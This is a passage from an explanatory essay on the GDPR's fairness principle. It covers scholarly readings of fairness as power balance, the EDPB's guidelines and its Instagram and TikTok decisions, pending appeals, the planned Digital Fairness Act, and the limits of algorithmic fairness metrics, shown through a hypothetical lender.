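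The model also places the GDPR awkwardly. Malgieri's table puts GDPR fairness in the third layer, with ordinary sellers and professionals, where the duties are mostly prohibitions. Yet the GDPR also binds dominant platforms and public authorities, and Malgieri argues elsewhere in the paper that its fairness principle requires controllers to manage adverse impacts. It makes more sense to place the GDPR in all three inner layers. The health insurer would then owe its customers more if it were the only one in the region.

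### Is fairness just transparency?

Some scholars reject the starting point of this argument. In a 2016 thesis on profiling, Sarah Eskens reads fairness as little more than transparency. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt do the same in a 2019 article on the inferences that companies draw from data. All three note that the GDPR doesn't define fairness and mentions it only alongside lawfulness or transparency. Eskens adds that the regulation never refers to "fair processing" by itself.

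Häuselmann and Custers, in *Substantive fairness in the GDPR*, call Eskens's last claim wrong, because Article 5 requires controllers to process data fairly. They add that a company can be completely open about using a discriminatory system, so transparency cannot guarantee a fair result. They also argue that the GDPR treats lawfulness, fairness and transparency as distinct duties, and that recital 39 calls for processing to be "lawful and fair" without mentioning transparency in the same sentence. Their last argument is that EU regulators have enforced fairness as an independent principle, and that the Court of Justice balances the actual interests at stake, as in *Google Spain*.

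The reply about distinct duties is the best of these, since a separate word should normally have a separate meaning. The example of the discriminatory system is less decisive, because Wachter and Mittelstadt could still argue that other laws should deal with bad outcomes.

Häuselmann and Custers also offer their own account of substantive fairness, with seven elements. Good faith, the absence of detrimental effects and respect for autonomy come from consumer law, and the ban on abusing a dominant position comes from competition law. The other three are non-discrimination, attention to vulnerability, and accuracy. They attach a question to each of the seven, such as whether the controller is exploiting an imbalance of power or how inaccurate its conclusions about people may be. The insurer could apply this list more easily than a general instruction to balance interests.

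Yet they concede that disregarding these elements, apart from non-discrimination, does not currently breach the GDPR, though they argue that it should. That concession is hard to reconcile with their claim that substantive fairness is already an essential part of Article 5. If it is, a serious failure of substantive fairness must already be unlawful, even if no regulator has yet acted on it. Malgieri more consistently holds that the duty already exists and that lawyers have underused it.

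### Can a controller apply it?

Even lawyers who accept a substantive reading may doubt that it can guide anyone. Maynard and Harrington's complaint about the lack of guidance applies more strongly to effects than to procedures. Kasirzadeh and Clifford call fairness "nebulous" and point out that controllers play a key role in deciding what is fair. In 2021 they saw no way to remove the uncertainty without rulings from the Court on concrete cases. They suspect that a business can fully control only its compliance with procedures, especially if its whole business model might be unfair. The uncertainty matters because a breach of Article 5 can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

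Malgieri and Niklas acknowledge a version of this problem when they accept that the rules on assessing vulnerability "might appear as blank provisions" that depend on the controller's goodwill. They suggest that codes of conduct, certification and guidelines from regulators could make the rules more specific. Häuselmann and Custers defend open principles because judges can adapt them to new technology, and they suggest concentrating on clear cases of unfairness, since people agree on those more easily than on what is fair. Courts have long applied similarly open standards, including good faith and reasonable care, but they did so through many decided cases. A principle with few decided cases gives an honest controller much less guidance.

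Power is also hard to measure. EU legislation on platforms uses countable proxies for it. Under the Digital Services Act, for example, the stricter duties start at 45 million monthly users in the EU. The GDPR has no such figure for fairness. An insurer could count its competitors, check what customers lose by switching and ask whether the law or their health obliges them to have cover. But dependence varies between customers of the same company. A healthy 25-year-old may have ten offers when a 60-year-old with heart disease has none. The insurer can estimate this for broad groups, which is probably enough to design safeguards but is a weaker basis for a fine, particularly if the regulator and the insurer disagree about which layer the insurer belongs to.

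### One general duty or several specific ones?

A narrower objection is that the GDPR addresses unequal power through specific provisions, not through a general duty. Recital 43 deals with consent, recital 42 with consent forms and Article 35 with high-risk processing. The requirement that the person's interests do not override the controller's is a condition of lawfulness only when the controller relies on legitimate interests, one of the six legal grounds. If fairness required the same balancing for all processing, it is hard to see why the legislature attached it to only one ground. One could reasonably conclude that the legislature meant to address imbalance only in the cases it specified.

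Malgieri's side has a good answer on effects. Article 5 applies to all processing, whatever the legal ground. So do Articles 24 and 25, which require controllers to adapt their safeguards to the likelihood and severity of the risks to people. Häuselmann and Custers add that before a controller reuses data for a new purpose without people's consent, it must consider the possible consequences for them and its relationship with them. They also cite the Court's practice of preferring the interpretation that makes a provision most effective. A fairness principle that only repeated the specific duties would have almost no effect.

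The case for a general duty to correct unequal power as such is weaker. The provisions that apply to all processing refer to risks, rights and consequences, while the references to imbalance are in the rules on consent and contract terms. An employer that reports wages to the tax office under a legal obligation, for example, has great power over its staff and no obvious way to reduce it. It can still check that the figures are right, limit who sees them and correct mistakes before they cost an employee money.

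## How regulators and algorithmic fairness researchers have used the idea

Since 2019 the EDPB has described fairness in terms close to Malgieri's, first in guidelines for controllers and then in binding decisions against Meta and TikTok. Research on algorithmic fairness is harder to connect with his reading, because most of its metrics don't measure power.

### Fourteen elements of fairness

Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their systems from the start. In *Guidelines 4/2019*, its guidance on that article, the EDPB says fairness rules out processing that is unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading. It lists 14 elements of fairness, many of which concern honesty and choice, such as presenting options neutrally and meeting people's reasonable expectations.

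Others are closer to Malgieri's reading. Controllers should not exploit people's needs or vulnerabilities, lock customers in unfairly or pass business risks on to them. They should avoid power imbalances and, where they can't, recognise them and take suitable countermeasures. Under the heading "fair algorithms", they should regularly check that their algorithms work as intended, correct any biases they find and explain to people how the algorithms work.

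The EDPB had already included non-exploitation, power balance and fair algorithms in its consultation draft of November 2019, two months before Malgieri spoke in Barcelona, so the overlap shows agreement rather than influence. The final version, from October 2020, is firmer on power, since the draft only asked controllers to avoid or mitigate imbalances "when possible". It also goes further on algorithms, where the draft required only information. It is softer on harm, because the draft ruled out any "detrimental" processing and the final version rules out only processing that is "unjustifiably" detrimental. This leaves room for dispute over cases such as the health insurer's food-based premiums, which harm some customers but may be justified.

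The two examples in the guidelines are also easier cases than the elements they illustrate. In one, a search engine wants more data for advertising and must not nudge users into agreeing. In the other, a streaming service may answer premium subscribers' general queries faster, but it must respect everyone's data protection rights equally. Neither involves a controller that presents an honest choice to people who have no real alternative.

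National regulators have described fairness in similar terms. Kasirzadeh and Clifford report that the British authority, the ICO, looks at how the processing affects individuals, what they expect and how transparent the processing is. The French authority, CNIL, wants to prevent unfair outcomes for groups as well as for individuals.

### Instagram's terms of use

The EDPB first applied these ideas to Meta. When the GDPR took effect, Instagram asked its users to accept new terms of use or leave the service. Meta's legal ground for advertising based on their behaviour was the performance of a contract, not consent, and it argued that it could not provide the service it had promised without such advertising. Many users could have thought they were consenting to the advertising when they clicked "Agree to Terms".

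Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads EU investigations of Meta because Meta's European headquarters are there. In its draft decision, it found a breach of transparency and treated whether Meta had misled users as part of that breach. The Italian authority objected that fairness was a separate matter. It argued that Meta had misrepresented its legal ground, had used the contract to justify collecting and reusing data on a massive scale, and had a markedly unbalanced relationship with its users. The Irish regulator replied that nobody had asked Meta to answer an allegation of unfairness.

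When national authorities disagree in this way, the EDPB settles the dispute with a decision that binds the lead authority. In its Instagram decision, adopted in December 2022, the EDPB (2023) sided with Italy. It pointed out that the original complaint had called Meta's conduct unfair, and held that fairness has "an independent meaning". It wrote that the principle's purpose is to address "power asymmetries between the data controllers and the data subjects" and cancel out their negative effects, which is very close to Malgieri's conclusion.

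The EDPB took the view that the Irish regulator had to consider how Meta's choice and presentation of its legal ground affected users, as well as whether that ground was valid and properly explained. Users faced a "take it or leave it" situation, with no comparable service to move to and no way to opt out of particular uses of their data. The EDPB concluded that this systematically disadvantaged them.

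The EDPB, however, based its finding mainly on the confusion over consent and the misleading way Meta had presented its service. It then cited the imbalance of power as a further reason. The decision therefore doesn't settle whether a dominant company would breach the fairness principle if it explained everything honestly but still offered no alternative.

The EDPB's press release *Facebook and Instagram decisions* says it ordered the Irish regulator to add a finding of unfairness to both decisions. The regulator then fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram, according to figures reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The law firm Bird & Bird breaks the Instagram fine down into €70 million for insufficient information, €60 million for unclear information and €50 million for the lack of a legal ground. These add up to the full €180 million,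 so the Instagram fine included no separate amount for unfairness.

### Two pop-ups on TikTok

In the TikTok case, fairness concerned screen design. TikTok made new accounts public by default, including those of children aged 13 to 17. The EDPB (2023) explains in its announcement of the decision that children who registered saw a pop-up whose right-hand button, "Skip", left the account public. When they went to upload a video, a second pop-up offered "Post Now" in bold, dark text and "Cancel" in lighter text. To post privately, a child had to cancel and then search for the privacy settings.

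Again Ireland led the investigation and did not include a breach of fairness in its draft. This time the German authorities objected. TikTok denied that the pop-ups were misleading and submitted an expert report on the question. It also complained that the objection relied on March 2022 EDPB guidelines about manipulative design, although the investigation covered July to December 2020.

In the Swedish translation of its decision, the EDPB (2024) answers that the duty comes from the GDPR and the Charter and applies whether or not guidelines exist. It adds, largely correctly, that its earlier guidance had already made the point. The 2019 draft of the guidelines on data protection by design already contained the search engine example and its rule against nudging, though the explicit warning against "deceptive or manipulative language or design" did not appear until October 2020, midway through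 the period.

The EDPB agreed with the German authorities that a practice is unfair if it makes it harder for people to keep their data private than to expose it. It repeated its statement about power asymmetries, citing three earlier decisions on Meta's services, and stressed that children were particularly vulnerable. The Irish regulator reprimanded TikTok, ordered it to remove the design and fined it €345 million for all the infringements together.

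The TikTok decision is better evidence than the Instagram decision that fairness is more than transparency. Ireland's regulator had found that TikTok broke specific information rules in Articles 12 and 13, but not the general transparency principle in Article 5. The EDPB still found a breach of the fairness principle in Article 5. The layout of the buttons mattered as well as what TikTok had told its users.

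The Swedish text is also relevant to Malgieri's comparison of languages. The Swedish GDPR uses "korrekt" (correct) in Article 5, but the translation of the decision mostly calls the same principle "rättvis behandling" (just or fair processing). It also uses "korrekthet" in a passage that names the three principles together, so the translators evidently treated the two terms as equivalent.

### Appeals that have not reached the question

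The EDPB's interpretation binds the Irish regulator in these cases, but only the EU courts can interpret Article 5 authoritatively. Two recent judgments dealt with related questions but did not settle this one.

In *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025), the Irish regulator challenged parts of the three Meta decisions before the EU General Court, disputing the EDPB's power to order it to open further investigations. The Brussels Times' *Personal data* reports that the court rejected the challenge and confirmed that the EDPB could order further investigations where an initial decision had gaps. The ruling strengthened the EDPB's position against national regulators, but the court did not have to decide what fairness requires.

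The second judgment concerned a company's right to sue. WhatsApp had challenged an earlier EDPB decision, and the General Court dismissed the case in 2022, ruling that WhatsApp could contest only the final Irish decision, before a national court. But the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) held on 10 February that companies can challenge such a decision directly.

This matters for fairness because TikTok has its own case. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-1030/23* (2023), the company asked the General Court to annul the whole decision, and one of its four arguments is that the EDPB was wrong in law to find that the pop-ups infringed Article 5(1)(a). LexisNexis' *EU Court of Justice opens direct actions before General Court against EDPB* (2026) reports that the WhatsApp ruling could allow similar stalled appeals to proceed. If the General Court reaches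 TikTok's argument on Article 5(1)(a), it will have to review a finding of unfairness directly. It could still decide the case on TikTok's other objections, about competence and procedure.

### The Digital Fairness Act and vulnerable consumers

The European Commission is also addressing many of the same practices through consumer law. Its review of the existing rules, published in October 2024, found that manipulative design, addictive features and personalised offers that exploit vulnerabilities were harming consumers online, and estimated the cost to consumers at €7.9 billion a year at least. The Commission consulted the public on a Digital Fairness Act in 2025 and, in its work programme, scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026.

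One difficult issue is whom such a law should protect. The usual test in EU consumer law is how a practice would affect an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The law gives extra protection to groups that are vulnerable because of characteristics such as age or infirmity. Natali Helberger and other consumer law scholars argue that anyone can be vulnerable online, because companies design the interfaces and know far more about their customers than their customers know about them.

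Business groups have generally defended the average consumer as the standard. They argue that companies need to know in advance whom they must protect, and that authorities should enforce the current rules better before legislators add new ones. The first argument is reasonable if the law simply declares everyone vulnerable, but it is much weaker against a ban on particular designs. TikTok, for example, could have made its two buttons equally prominent without finding out anything about the children who used them.

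A consumer statute could also address some of the harms that the GDPR is now being used to cover. Kasirzadeh and Clifford cite the lawyer Michael Butterworth, who thought that the ICO was stretching "fair" processing to cover the collective harms of AI and that legislators might need to set limits themselves. Malgieri's reading is open to the same criticism, since it relies on one undefined word to cover many kinds of harm.

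### A lender with equal approval rates

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from men and 100 from women, and approves 60 from each group. Under statistical parity, a common fairness metric, the approval rates should be the same. Both are 60%, so the lender passes.

Now suppose the lender is the only one in the area willing to serve people without a credit history. It makes every applicant install an app that collects their location and contacts, and it uses these data to decide who gets a loan and to set interest rates. An applicant who refuses can't get a loan from anyone.

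The calculation uses only each applicant's group and the lender's decision, so it ignores the app. If the lender dropped the app, relied on bank statements and approved the same 120 people, the difference would still be zero, even though the applicants would have given up far less privacy. The metric also leaves out interest rates, so the 60 women could be paying more than the 60 men.

Under Malgieri's test, it matters that applicants depend heavily on this lender, that few people would expect their contacts to affect the price of a loan, and that some may pay more because they live in a poor area or work at night. The lender would have to look for ways to reduce those effects, such as letting applicants send payslips instead. It could fail the test while passing the metric. A lender with modest, optional data collection might pass the test but fail the metric by approving 60 men and only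 30 women.

Processing isn't unfair merely because applicants cannot refuse it, because any responsible lender has to know something about an applicant's income. In an example from the EDPB's guidelines, a bank wants to fetch customers' tax data directly from the authorities. The bank needs financial information to consider a loan, but it doesn't need direct access, because customers can supply the documents themselves. It therefore makes direct access optional and off by default.

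However, the EDPB uses that example to explain lawfulness, and a lawyer might also treat the app as a question of lawfulness. If the contacts are unnecessary, the lender may have no valid legal ground for collecting them, and it probably also breaches the rule against collecting more data than it needs. Fairness adds a separate requirement only if the lender can justify the data under those rules and applicants still bear a burden that the lender could reasonably reduce. This role is narrower than Malgieri's general formula suggests.

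### Can a metric supply the missing standard?

Kasirzadeh and Clifford examined whether fairness metrics could make the legal principle more definite. If fairness depends on effects, as Malgieri holds, a controller needs a way to tell whether it has struck a fair balance, and a numerical measure would be convenient.

They considered several measures of fairness. The simplest is to withhold sensitive attributes such as race from the algorithm, but in a segregated city a postcode can reveal much the same information. Statistical parity can mislead when the groups really differ in the quality the algorithm predicts. "Equality of opportunity" requires qualified people to have the same chance of success whatever their group, but it may leave an existing gap between the groups. Other metrics require similar treatment for similar individuals, or test whether the prediction would change if a person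 had been of another race. Someone must then decide what makes two people similar, or what else about a person would have been different.

The choice of measure affects who gets a loan. Suppose 70 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women would repay, and the lender could identify them perfectly. If it approves exactly those people, it satisfies equality of opportunity because every creditworthy applicant gets a loan, but it fails statistical parity because it approves 70% of men and 50% of women. If it approves 60 people in each group instead, it satisfies parity but must turn away at least ten men who would have repaid.

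Kasirzadeh and Clifford point to mathematical results showing that, except in trivial cases, no algorithm can satisfy certain attractive fairness metrics at once. For example, suppose a lender's risk scores are imperfect but equally reliable for men and women, so that in either group one in five people with a score of 20% defaults. If the groups default at different overall rates, the scores cannot also produce equal average errors for both.

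With more than twenty definitions of fairness to choose from, a controller could often find one it satisfies. Kasirzadeh and Clifford warn that this would give controllers great freedom to call their processing fair. They also object that the metrics mainly measure bias between groups, whereas discrimination is only one of the unfair outcomes the GDPR covers. They still accept that a controller can use metrics in an impact assessment, as long as it doesn't treat a good result as proof of compliance.

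This conclusion is sound, though it is easier to defend for some metrics than for others. A researcher could measure how many applicants had another offer, or how much worse off people are if they refuse to share data. These figures would be better evidence about power than an approval rate is. The hard part would be deciding how much dependence is too much, which is a legal judgement.

### Fairness in impact assessments

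Kasirzadeh and Clifford also reviewed regulators' guidance to controllers on impact assessments, where one would expect practical advice on fair outcomes. They found no reference to the fairness principle in the Article 29 Working Party's guidance, the French and Irish authorities' general guidance, the ICO's template, or the European Data Protection Supervisor's report on assessments by EU institutions. Other ICO documents mentioned fairness only briefly, for instance in advice to explain errors in an AI system that could affect fairness.

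They suggest that regulators had come to see these assessments as a matter of procedure and accountability. They think fairness belongs in at least three parts of Article 35: deciding whether a risk is high, examining automated decisions that significantly affect people, and judging whether the processing is necessary and proportionate.

The omission may be less serious than it looks, because the Working Party's guidance treated an imbalance of power as a reason to regard people as vulnerable. Controllers that followed it therefore had to consider power, even though the guidance never linked this to fairness. Still, a controller could list "employees" as a vulnerable group, add a few security measures and never consider whether the processing was fair to them. Kasirzadeh and Clifford themselves come close to treating fairness as procedure when they write that a thorough assessment will often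 be a large part of doing what is fair, but the lender could assess its app very thoroughly and keep it anyway.

### Forty-eight citations

Crossref, which records references between scholarly publications, had counted 48 citations of Malgieri's 2020 paper by April 2026. That is a respectable number for a legal paper at a conference centred on computer science, but it includes works that only mention the paper in passing.

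Kasirzadeh and Clifford draw on Malgieri's 2020 argument, and its focus on effects helps to explain why they look for a standard beyond procedure. But their case against metrics doesn't depend on Malgieri alone, because the EDPB's list would have led them to the same conclusion. Häuselmann and Custers also defend a substantive reading, using their own list. Czarnocki objected to Malgieri's work on vulnerability. Malgieri develops the 2020 argument most fully in *Scalable Fairness*.

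The EDPB's wording comes closest to Malgieri's, but the EDPB cites no academic article in its reasoning on fairness in the Instagram and TikTok decisions. It cites the GDPR, the Charter, its own guidelines and the arguments of national regulators.
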